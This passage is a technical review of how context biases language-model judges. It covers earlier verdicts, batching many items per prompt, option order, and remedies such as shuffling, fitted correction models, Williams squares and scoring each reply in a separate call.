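This can explain why some histories pull the next verdict toward the earlier ones and others push it away. An invented history can attach a verdict to an item that doesn't deserve it, and a displayed score may come without any other item to compare. Little or nothing then counteracts the pull of the earlier verdict. A judge's own verdicts usually fit the items, so contrast with the items can outweigh that pull. The same reasoning applies to Temkit's invented histories, whose verdicts were accurate, and to *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), where three models were less likely to accept a research proposal just after accepting another.

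One-sided histories may also pull later verdicts toward the same answer for a simpler reason. A language model continues text, and after ten answers of "no", another "no" continues the pattern. A mixed history has no such pattern to continue, and it might even lead a model to balance its answers. *B-score* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o could see its earlier answers, it chose each of two politicians about half of the time if asked for a random choice, but kept giving the same name if asked for an opinion. Borderline items might lead to some of the same balancing, but nobody seems to have tested that.

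The source of the earlier verdicts may matter little. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, the recorded decisions had an effect of 41 to 46 points on DeepSeek, whether the past cases appeared in a user's message, the model's own message or the output of a search tool.

In the most direct test on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. Its approval rate for the borderline requests was 9 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials. This matches the rough estimate for contrast, but with only 32 requests the 95% interval runs from −27 to +5 points, so the true effect could also be zero or a small assimilation effect.

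## Language-model judges: many items in one prompt

Developers can also put many items in a single prompt and ask the judge for a list of verdicts. This saves money because the instructions, which can be longer than the items, appear only once per prompt. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) give the example of labelling 100,000 texts on four questions. This takes 400,000 calls with one text and one question per prompt. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt reduces that to 4,000 calls and cuts the cost by more than 80%.

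A judge that receives a batch of items in one prompt processes every text before it writes its first verdict, so later items can affect its verdicts on earlier ones. This can't happen in a conversation, where the judge receives the items one at a time. In both settings, the texts of other items and the verdicts already written can affect a verdict, but only the texts can affect the first verdict in a batch.

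### What a new batch changes

Xie and Alanwar measured the combined effect on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated social media comments for harm on five levels, graded students' short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and guessed how many stars a reviewer had given. The researchers converted each rating into a yes-or-no decision about whether the comment was at least insulting or harassing, whether the answer was fully correct, or whether the review gave four stars or more. Each model judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. The models always wrote their most likely verdict, so random sampling could not cause a verdict to change.

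For their baselines of trivial edits, the researchers kept the batches as they were and renamed the item labels or reworded the instruction. They also processed the same prompts one at a time instead of several in parallel, which changes only rounding errors. These are the shares of decisions that changed, from the least to the most affected model:

| Change | Harm | Short answers | Star ratings |
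|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts processed one at a time | 0.9–2.1% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Item labels renamed | 3.5–5.9% | 1.6–6.0% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Instruction reworded | 4.4–6.5% | 4.2–8.4% | 1.3–2.2% |
| New random batches | 13.0–16.2% | 10.7–21.7% | 2.9–3.9% |

On the harm and short-answer tasks, new batches changed more decisions than the largest baseline for the same model, by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions on the same tasks, 4 to 9 points more than the largest baseline. The effect may shrink as models get larger, but one or two larger models per family are too few to establish a trend.

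On the easy task, star ratings, the models' written ratings changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as four and five stars. Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar had set a minimum effect size for calling the result general. The effect reached that minimum for short answers but not for star ratings, so they claim an effect only for ambiguous judgments.

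Models' decisions about items they were unsure about when they saw them alone changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time, but decisions about items they were sure about still changed 6% to 21% of the time. Even with only five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those for the same items alone.

### How accuracy can hide changed decisions

These effects barely changed the judges' agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Compared with judging items alone, batching changed the AUROC of the five smaller models by between −0.033 and +0.010.

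Pipal and colleagues found similar stability in eight commercial models. The models labelled 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy. With 250 or more, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points. The researchers conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

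This can be true even if many individual decisions depend on the batch. Xie and Alanwar give a simple identity for two rounds of grading:

flip rate = error rate in round 1 + error rate in round 2 − 2 × share of items wrong in both

Suppose a judge gets 200 of 1,000 comments wrong when it sees them alone and 200 wrong when it sees them in batches, so its accuracy is 80% both times. If 130 comments are wrong in both rounds, batching has corrected 70 errors and introduced 70 new ones, and 14% of decisions have flipped. At the error rates in the experiment, accuracy could stay the same with a flip rate anywhere from zero to at least 41%.

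Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and measured only accuracy, so their results can't show how often a tweet's label depends on its batch. Their models' labels may depend on it less than those of the small open models. The researchers published all their raw outputs, so somebody could count the labels that changed when tweets were batched instead of labelled alone, without running a model again.

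Errors that cancel out matter little to a researcher estimating what share of tweets concern a topic, but they matter more to the person whose comment a platform removes. The changes don't always cancel out, though. Gemma-4, one of the five smaller models, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. If a developer started batching between two versions of a chatbot, the measured rate of harm could fall by more than a third with no change in the chatbot. Among comments targeting a race in an earlier sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% when it saw them alone and 35% in batches, while the share GLM-4 flagged rose from 49% to 55%.

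*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) measured how many individual decisions changed when models judged 20 studies per prompt instead of one. A systematic review summarises all the research on a question, and reviewers begin by screening thousands of titles and abstracts for relevance. Depending on the review, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions changed, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. These figures include the effect of the new prompt format as well as that of the other studies in the prompt.

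One review had 2,048 candidate studies, 71 of them relevant. In batches, Llama found 29 relevant studies that it had missed, but it dropped 13 that it had found and wrongly included another 72 irrelevant ones, so 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. The score still rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because the researchers used a measure that penalises missed studies more than false alarms. That weighting is reasonable for screening, but the score alone doesn't show that Llama lost relevant studies.

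The direction of the shift depended on how common relevant studies were. In the four reviews where at most 17% were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 points. In the only review where about half were relevant, the share fell by 25 points. GPT-5-mini's share fell by 11 points in that review, rose by 6 in one other, and hardly changed in the rest. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may adjust its verdicts towards including an intermediate proportion of each batch, which resembles the human tendency to use every point on a scale. A judge that did this would overestimate how often a rare kind of harm occurs. But the evidence is weak, because only one review was balanced and the reviews also differed in their topics and criteria.

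A sentence telling Llama the true share of relevant studies changed none of the 6,642 decisions it made when it judged studies in batches. This is odd, because the same sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of its decisions when it judged studies one at a time. The sentence might never have reached the model in the batch runs.

Decisions can also change in ways that rankings don't show. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compares five trained models that score several search results in one prompt. The models ranked results almost equally well, but when the results appeared in a different order, the sets that passed a score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84.

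### Editing the texts or the verdicts

To find out whether the effect comes from the neighbours' texts or from the verdicts on them, Xie and Alanwar placed 200 items per task in the middle of a batch and then at the end. They stopped the model just before its verdict on the item and edited what came before. On harm and short answers, inserting the neighbours' texts from another batch changed 9% to 26% of decisions, and inserting another batch's verdicts changed 7% to 23%. Replacing both together changed 9% to 22%, often less than replacing either one alone.

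This is probably because replacing only the texts or only the verdicts leaves the two mismatched. The prompt may then contain a death threat that the model has apparently marked as harmless. In many of the cases where the two kinds of edit disagreed most, the mismatched versions left the model's probability closer to 50%. The figures for a single route therefore probably include some confusion from the mismatch and shouldn't be read as that route's share of ordinary flips.

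Other edits show that the content of earlier verdicts affects later decisions. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those the model gave when it judged the same neighbours alone changed only 2% to 12%, perhaps because those verdicts fit the texts.

No verdicts precede the first slot, so it offers a comparison without edits. When the researchers kept an item in its slot and reordered the other items, 4% of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 10% to 12% in the later slots they tested. This suggests that earlier verdicts account for much of the effect, although the first item, unlike the rest, also has no text before it.

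The texts of other items in a prompt can change how a model judges an item, even when the model doesn't write a list of verdicts. In a separate test on Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar used Jev, a closed model that returns a probability for each item instead. Judging 16 comments per request rather than one changed 9% of decisions in one dataset and 11% in another, while repeated runs of the same batches differed on less than 2%.

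### Order, slot and neighbours

Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of an item's neighbours, their order and the item's own slot by changing only some of them at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on harm:

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order and slot, with the same neighbours | 12.8% |
| Neighbours and their order, with the same slot | 13.0% |
| All three | 14.9% |

Keeping an item's neighbours the same reduces flips by 2.1 points, and keeping its slot the same reduces them by 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours, or from neighbours that matter only in certain slots. Another set of batches, in which items kept both their slot and their neighbours, shows that nearly all of the 10.9 points come from order.

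Flip rates can be subtracted in this way because a flip rate is twice the variance of the decision. An item that gets a "yes" in a share p of contexts has the flip chance given earlier, 2p(1 − p), and its decision has variance p(1 − p). When the neighbours, their order and the slot are random and independent, this variance divides exactly into a part for each and a part for their interactions.

Across the five models and two tasks, order accounted for 62% to 80% of flips, the slot for 5% to 17%, and the choice of neighbours for up to 14%. Because of the mathematics of thresholds, reshuffling a batch a few times doesn't solve most of the problem, and the neighbours matter more than their share of flips suggests.

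### The square-root rule

Suppose that behind each decision is a hidden score, and the judge says "yes" when the score is above a threshold. The score depends mainly on the item and partly on its context. Let D be the share of the total variance in scores that comes from context. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the median, Xie and Alanwar show that the share of decisions that differ between two random contexts is

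flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

Context that supplies 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of decisions, and context that supplies 10% flips 14.4%.

A shift in an item's score can change a decision only if the score is close enough to the threshold. The number of items that close is proportional to the typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. When context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, the typical shift is a tenth of the total standard deviation, which is enough to move many borderline items across the threshold.

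Accuracy measures respond differently, with AUROC falling roughly in proportion to D itself. For a judge with an AUROC of about 0.80, context that supplies 10% of the variance (D = 0.10) would flip 14% of decisions but lower AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. In the experiment, D was between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and short answers.

The bell curve is an assumption, and it implies that context matters equally for every item, which is unlikely. But the model predicted patterns that the researchers had not used to fit it. For example, its predictions of the share of items whose decisions varied across six batches were off by an average of 0.4 points.

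The rule also explains why the choice of neighbours looked unimportant in the subtraction. On average, that choice supplied about 15% of the variance due to context. Removing it would leave 92% (√0.85) of the flips, so it seems to account for only 8%. But if it were the only contextual influence, it would still cause 39% (√0.15) as many flips as the whole context does.

### Voting over reorderings

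BatchPrompt, a proposed remedy, grades the same batch in several orders and takes the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with up to nine orders on two random divisions of the items into batches, then compared the majority verdicts between divisions. The number of verdicts that flipped was 71% to 76% of the single-order number with three orders, 60% to 69% with five, and 52% to 60% with nine. Using nine orders takes nine times as many grading calls as using one.

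The square-root rule explains most of this. In these runs, the choice of neighbours accounted for about 17% of the variance due to context. Reordering can't reduce that part, because the same 25 items stay together. Averaging the scores from nine orders would cut the other 83% to a ninth of that, or about 9%, leaving 26% of the original variance. √0.26 is 0.51, so about half of the flips would remain. A majority vote does slightly worse because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold, and over all models and tasks it left 56%. Under the fitted model, even unlimited reorderings would leave 4.5% to 8.9% of items with different verdicts in the two divisions.

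Voting over batches with different neighbours averages out all three influences, but the resulting verdicts still differ from those the model gives to items alone. Verdicts from a single batch disagreed with the standalone verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and a majority vote over fifteen batches disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Part of the difference is that some models flag fewer items in batches. Adjusting the threshold so that batches gave as many positive decisions as single prompts reduced the average disagreement from 12.6% to 10.4%.

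A model's verdict on an item judged alone is sometimes less accurate than its majority verdict across fifteen batches. When the two disagreed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

### Several criteria for one answer

Developers also save calls by asking a judge about all the criteria in a rubric at once. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, this made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more lenient. It also lowered the model's accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, and the agreement between its repeated calls, each in seven of eight settings. GPT-OSS-20B, the larger judge, changed much less.

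The experiment also tested using a judge's verdicts to train another model. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the judge's verdicts determined the reward for each response. The model learns from differences between the eight rewards, so it learns nothing when they are all equal. Judging criteria together made these ties more common in all eight settings. Models trained with the combined prompt scored higher in only six of 16 comparisons, but if the two methods were equally good, six or fewer wins would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. The evidence that judging criteria together makes verdicts less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes training worse.

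### The order of options and criteria

A prompt with one output and one question can still contain a list, such as a description of each score from 1 to 5. The order of this list can change a standalone score much as context does, although it isn't part of an item's context. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges ten versions of a five-point scale, arranged so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 25% to 31% of the time, depending on the dataset, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 23% to 28% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20%. Telling the judges to ignore the order barely reduced the bias.

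When judges scored several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the most and least favourable places was usually a few tenths of a point on the five-point scale, and the largest was 0.80. This effect of place is closer to an effect of neighbouring items, because the judge has already scored the earlier criteria when it scores a later one.

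Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once with the score options in a fixed order and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may come only from breaking ties. With a fixed order, a judge gives whole-number scores and nearly always gives an answer the same score again, so two answers will often tie for first place, whereas averages rarely tie. This would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, changed its top answer as often as the other judges.

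For judges whose agreement with human scores improved, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, and using five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

Classification has the same weakness. In *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025), three Llama models sorted 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Shuffling the options, or asking what the paper's main contribution was not, changed 5% to 25% of the labels. Larger models were more consistent. In the rarer categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts', and so would pass an accuracy check, were unreliable under these changes.

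The wording and number of options can also change scores while leaving the ranking of items almost unchanged. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested Jev and two similar models, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These typed decision models return a choice or score with probabilities but no explanation, and developers use them as cheap judges. The paper's audit collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, helpful answers and summaries.

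Jev's humour scores fell by 7.6 points on a common scale from 0 to 100 when seven levels replaced the usual four. Jev's scores for a summary's relevance rose by 5.9 points when three levels replaced five. The descriptions of the levels changed too, so the number of levels may not be the cause. Jev's rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96 between formats. A developer who only wants the best of ten answers could use either format, but a pass mark chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

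Perplexity Decider gave exactly the same score each time the researchers repeated a request. But its humour scores were 21 points higher when they told it that earlier readers had rated the text highly than when they told it that earlier readers had rated the text poorly.

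## Does shuffling and averaging remove the bias?

Evaluators who worry about context effects often shuffle the items and average the scores. Mathur and colleagues reason that if each rater sees the items in a separate random order, an item follows a good item for some raters and a bad one for others. Context then adds noise instead of a consistent bias, and the noise shrinks as more scores are averaged.

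The argument for shuffling and averaging assumes that every rater gets a new random order, that context then shifts all items by the same amount on average, and that comparisons between averages are therefore sound. In practice, raters often share one order, and when verdicts are yes-or-no, equal shifts can still make comparisons between averages unfair. Even a sound comparison between averages doesn't help someone who needs the score of a single item.

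### One shuffle for all raters

When raters all see the items in the same shuffled order, averaging cannot remove the error they share, as the translation ratings showed. Li and Ding make the same point about LLM judges. If every run reuses one random order, an item's average settles on a value that depends on that order.

How much a shared order matters depends on what the evaluator averages. Suppose that each extra point of quality in the previous item lowers the next score by 0.25 points, and that quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. The shift in an item's score then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and adding raters doesn't reduce it if they all see the items in the same order. But if the batch contains 50 answers from each of two models, both models' answers follow a mixture of good and bad ones, so most of the shifts cancel. This leaves an error of about 0.1 points in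 the difference between the models' average scores. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues expected rankings of translation systems to remain reliable under a shared order, even though the scores of individual translations did not.

Shuffling also doesn't remove the range effect if some raters score only the first model's answers and others only the second's. The evaluator has to combine both models' answers into one set before shuffling them.

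### Equal pushes and unequal changes

For numerical scores, separate random orders come close to what the defence promises. The remaining problem is that an item can't follow itself, so the best item in a set has slightly worse neighbours than the others do. If the previous item shifts a score by b for every point of its quality above the average, then in a set of n items

average shift = −b × (quality − average quality) / n

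With b = −0.25 and 30 items, this widens the differences between items by less than 1% and never changes their order. The defence is weaker near the ends of the scale, because contrast can't raise a score that is already 10 out of 10.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the problem at the ends of the scale affects every item. Statisticians usually model such verdicts using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a yes. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, +3 about 95% and −3 about 5%. If context lowers every item's log-odds by the same amount, the chance of a yes changes much more for a borderline item than for a clear one.

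An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can distort a comparison. All of group A's items have log-odds of 0. Half of group B's have +3 and half have −3. Context lowers an item's log-odds by 1 half of the time and otherwise has no effect:

| Items | Chance of a yes, judged alone | With the push | Average over both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 27% | 38% |
| Group B, clear yes | 95% | 88% | 92% |
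| Group B, clear no | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Group B, all items | 50% | 45% | 47% |

The groups tie when the judge sees each item alone, but in context group B leads by 9 percentage points, 47% to 38%. Shuffling had fully balanced the order, since every item received the same shift in log-odds equally often. Running more batches would measure the two rates more precisely, and the false lead would eventually become statistically significant. If context raised the log-odds by 1 instead, group A would lead by 62% to 53%.

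### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

Li and Ding studied how real judges behave under random shuffling. They gave 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. The 200 batches produced 6,000 verdicts per judge.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). A judge unaffected by context could also show a gap, because a proposal it has just accepted can't appear again in the same batch. If it always accepted the same 20 of the 30 proposals, it would accept 20 of the remaining 29 after a rejection but only 19 after an acceptance. That difference of 3.4 points is the most the design can produce by itself, and it is below the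 interval.

To describe the verdicts, Li and Ding use a model with four parts:

log-odds of acceptance = item quality + β × previous verdict + γ × first place + batch leniency

The previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. First place is 1 for the opening item of a batch and 0 for the rest. Batch leniency is a random number, zero on average, that makes the judge more or less likely to accept items throughout one batch. Li and Ding want a formula that reproduces a language model's verdicts well enough to correct them, and they don't claim that the model works this way internally.

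Gemini's estimated β was −0.53, which affects borderline proposals far more than clear ones:

| Chance after a rejection | Chance after an acceptance | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 13 |
| 90% | 84% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 |

Claude's β was about twice as large, at −1.06, and its verdicts two and three places back also had negative effects on the next one (−0.38 and −0.31). GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts were affected by the previous verdict and the one three places back. Leniency varied a lot between batches, even though all contained the same proposals. In a batch one standard deviation stricter than average, a proposal's chance of passing would drop from 50% to 34% with Gemini and to 25% with GPT-5.4-mini.

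Li and Ding then tested the fitted models, without refitting them, on 100 new batches of the same proposals. They simulated each judge's verdicts on these batches 500 times. They counted how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection and then an acceptance, occurred one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell inside the simulations' 95% ranges, which were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide. The two outside the ranges were both for GPT-5.4-mini.

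This is a good result, but 36 overstates the number of separate tests. The frequencies of the four possible pairs add up to 100%, and all of them depend on the judge's overall acceptance rate, so each judge provides only about four independent numbers. The test also pooled all the proposals, so it couldn't show whether context shifts every proposal's log-odds by the same amount, as the correction assumes.

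### Why picking the best item still works

An evaluator who only needs to pick the best of several items can usually rely on shuffling and averaging. A better item has a higher chance of acceptance in any given context, so its average chance is also higher over the same mix of contexts. The log-odds curve shrinks some differences between items but never reverses them.

The mixtures differ slightly, again because an item can't follow itself. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, the best item will have the highest acceptance rate if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a certain margin. For a judge with Gemini's β, their formula gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points with 30 items and about 12 points with six. A smaller lead may also be enough, because under a contrast effect the best item benefits from having slightly weaker neighbours than its rivals have.

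### Why comparing two groups can fail

Developers often want to know whether one group of outputs is better than another, such as the answers of a new model and an old one. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average log-odds of its items and show what the difference in average acceptance rates measures instead. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

measured difference ≈ slope × true difference + ½ × curvature × (variance of A − variance of B)

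The slope only converts log-odds into percentages, but the other term can make two equally good groups look different when one is more varied. Using more batches doesn't shrink this term.

In one simulation, two groups of 15 items had the same average log-odds, −0.5, but the standard deviation was 1.27 in group A and 0.11 in group B. A test comparing the groups' average acceptance rates gave a false positive in 18% of simulated experiments with 30 batches and in 55% of those with 150. With 150 batches, group A had the higher acceptance rate in 98% of experiments. When the groups were equally varied and A was better, the simple average did as well as the fitted model.

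However, most of the false difference in this simulation comes from measuring quality in log-odds and then averaging percentages, not from context. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfectly separable judge would accept about 40.5% of group A and 37.8% of group B, a gap of nearly 3 points even when each item is judged alone. Adding the context effects that Li and Ding estimated for Gemini leaves the gap about the same size.

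The invented groups A and B avoid this confusion because they tie on both measures when judged alone, so the whole gap comes from context. If the push were Gemini's β instead of −1, and still affected half of the verdicts, that gap would be about 5 points. Few real comparisons involve one group made up entirely of borderline items and another with none, so the distortion will usually be smaller.

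Developers therefore have to decide which measure they want. If they want to know what share of a chatbot's replies a judge would call harmful, they need a percentage, and average log-odds can be misleading. Raising a reply's chance of being called harmful from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the average log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. Log-odds make more sense when the verdicts roughly measure an underlying quality that has no natural upper limit.

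### What fitting the model repairs

Fitting the model to the shuffled verdicts estimates each item's quality and the strength of the context effects together. In the invented example, group A's items would get a yes 50% of the time without the push and 27% with it, so the estimates would be a quality of 0 and a push of −1. The push is the same for every item in log-odds, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one group's average quality from the other's.

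In Li and Ding's simulation, the standard test based on the fitted model wrongly declared a difference between equal groups 3.8% to 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The correction held up fairly well when the model was too simple. Li and Ding simulated a judge that, like Claude, reacts to its last three verdicts, and fitted a model that includes only the last one. These are the false-positive rates:

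| Batches | Simple average | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 60 | 38.0% | 10.5% |
| 90 | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| 150 | 70.5% | 5.5% |

With 30 batches, the fitted model was hardly better than the simple average, partly because the test resamples whole batches and needs many of them. Ninety prompts would also be enough to judge each of the 30 items alone three times.

Li and Ding also tried the correction on a real comparison. Two statistical methods, called glasso and GNC-lasso, had each picked 25 pairs of related terms from a collection of statistics papers. The judges decided whether the 15 pairs unique to each method were meaningful, in 160 shuffled batches. An earlier human evaluation had favoured GNC-lasso, so a positive difference agrees with it:

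| Judge | Difference in acceptance rates | Difference in average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | +2.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points, not significant | +1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | −0.18, not significant |

The fitted model agrees with the human evaluation for two judges and is inconclusive for the third, while the simple average is significantly wrong for Gemini. This support is weaker than it looks because the human evaluation comes from the paper that introduced GNC-lasso, which Li co-wrote. Many pairs also got the same verdict in every batch, including 60% of them when Gemini was the judge. When a judge always accepts a pair, the data put no upper limit on its log-odds, so the estimate depends heavily on an extra assumption that keeps it finite. Because the two columns measure different things, their disagreement doesn't show how much context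 mattered.

The fitted model also doesn't show how the judge would rate an item alone. Li and Ding collected no standalone verdicts, and Xie and Alanwar found that even the majority verdict over fifteen random batches often differed from the standalone one. Turning the estimates back into percentages therefore requires choosing a context, and the choice matters a great deal for Claude. In a simulated batch of six equally good items, the fitted model puts Claude's chance of accepting the first at 91%, the second at 42%, and the rest at between 51% and 54%.

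Researchers have developed similar corrections for human evaluators. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) considers an evaluator who scores candidates one by one and can't revise earlier scores. There is only one sequence, so there are no other orders to average over. Wang and Pananjady model how the evaluator gradually calibrates the scale, and use the model to correct the ranking as the scores come in. In simulations and on scores from crowd workers, the corrected ranking was often more accurate than one based on the raw scores.

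### Balancing the order instead of leaving it to chance

Random orders are fair only on average, so in a small experiment one item may come first too often or repeatedly follow the strongest item. Counterbalancing prevents this by choosing the orders so that every item appears equally often in each position, or equally often after each of the other items. Using every possible order would achieve both, but four items have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

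A Latin square needs far fewer. It is a set of orders in which every item appears once in each position. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from a statistics course, gives two squares for four items:

| Rater | Ordinary Latin square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

In the ordinary square, B follows A three times and never follows C or D. If A is an excellent answer and raters show contrast, B will get low scores from three of the four raters. In the Williams square, each item comes first once and follows each of the others once.

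Williams (1949) devised such squares in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same material. An even number of items needs as many orders as there are items, and an odd number needs twice as many. MRC CBU's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* gives a recipe that, for six items, starts with the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Each new order is made by adding 1 to every number in the previous order and replacing 7 with 1. The recipe works because the steps between neighbours in the first order (+1, +4, +3, +2 and +5, counting 1 as the number after 6) are all different. Adding the same number to every item preserves these steps, so across the six orders each item follows every other item exactly once. An odd number of items also needs the reverse of every order.

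Researchers have used these squares with human raters. *edibble* (2023), a paper about software for designing experiments, describes a study in which people assessed compositions by beginners in Japanese. The study used three squares, each with ten orders, to account for possible effects of the previous composition.

Li and Ding tested how much a Williams square helps an evaluator pick the best of six items. They made the task hard, with one item slightly better than five equal ones, and simulated 10,000 experiments for each condition. These are the shares in which the best item had the highest average:

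| Judge simulated | Batches | Random orders | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Claude | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Claude | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% |

The square gained 1 to 3 percentage points with the simulated Claude and nothing with the simulated Gemini. Claude strongly favours the first item, so it helps to put every item first equally often. Gemini treats all positions much the same, so there is little to balance. The gain should also shrink in larger sets, where first place is a smaller share of the positions. Fitting the model to randomly ordered verdicts worked about as well as the square, and combining the two added little.

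Williams squares did no better than random orders for comparing groups. In the simulation with equally good groups, the more varied group had the higher acceptance rate in 98.1% of experiments with random orders and 98.5% with Williams squares. Balancing removes differences in how often items appear in each context, but the same shift in log-odds still changes some items' chances of acceptance more than others'.

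The basic square also balances only the item immediately before each one. Designers usually ignore effects from further back because they tend to be negligible, according to Penn State, but Claude's verdicts on proposals depended on the verdict three places earlier. Williams described squares that balance all earlier items, ignoring interactions between them. These need n(n − 1) orders for n items, so seven items would take 42 orders, and n must be a prime or a power of a prime.

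### Scores of single items

None of this helps much when an individual score matters, for example when a developer removes one harmful answer from a training set. Giving each rater a separate random order turns the context effect on an item into noise, but the noise stays in each score. With the contrast effect from the earlier example, the context error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging the ratings of three raters reduces it to 0.29, and averaging fifteen reduces it to 0.13.

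Yes-or-no verdicts on single items also improve slowly. When context effects are small, averaging a judge's underlying scores over M random contexts divides the number of changed verdicts by only about √M, according to Xie and Alanwar's square-root rule. Halving the changes takes four contexts per item, and removing 90% takes a hundred.

A stable average can hide this problem, as it did when judges graded items in batches. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models that return a choice without an explanation, and shuffled the answer options. On tasks with ordered labels, such as ratings, a model gave the same answer under two random orders for only 58% to 78% of items, yet shuffling changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

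Averaging over many orders also can't correct errors that the order didn't cause. In the same experiments, the models used too little of the scale, and shuffling the options reduced this only slightly. Xu and colleagues found that balancing the order of score descriptions removes a judge's bias toward certain positions, but doesn't always bring its scores closer to people's.

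## Rating procedures that reduce context effects

Shuffling spreads context effects across items, but other procedures can keep them out of the scores. An LLM judge can score each reply in a separate call, so that no other reply can influence the score. Human raters can't deliberately forget the previous reply, so a team can only weaken, measure or correct for its effect.

### One reply per prompt

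Rating each reply in its own conversation removes the influence of the previous item, the rest of the set and the reply's position in it. Starting a new conversation after every ten replies would protect the first reply in each conversation but probably not the rest, since Temkit found shifts about as large after five earlier verdicts as after fifty.

The drawback is that developers pay for the instructions again with every reply. Prompt caching reduces this cost. A language model of the usual design reads from left to right, so its processing of the instructions doesn't depend on the reply that follows. The provider can store that work and reuse it, as long as the instructions come first and never change. Suppose that the instructions take 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), each reply takes 400, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Reading 600 replies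 then costs as much as this many tokens at full price:

| Method | Full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One reply per prompt, no caching | 2,040,000 |
| One reply per prompt, instructions cached | 420,000 |
| 25 replies per prompt | 312,000 |

With these prices, isolation costs about a third more than batches of 25. Without caching, it costs more than six times as much.

Response caching can ruin a test because it returns a stored answer when the same request arrives twice. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, planned to have LLM judges score each response three times, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies from a cache, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found the copies because the study had recorded the identifier of every judge response.

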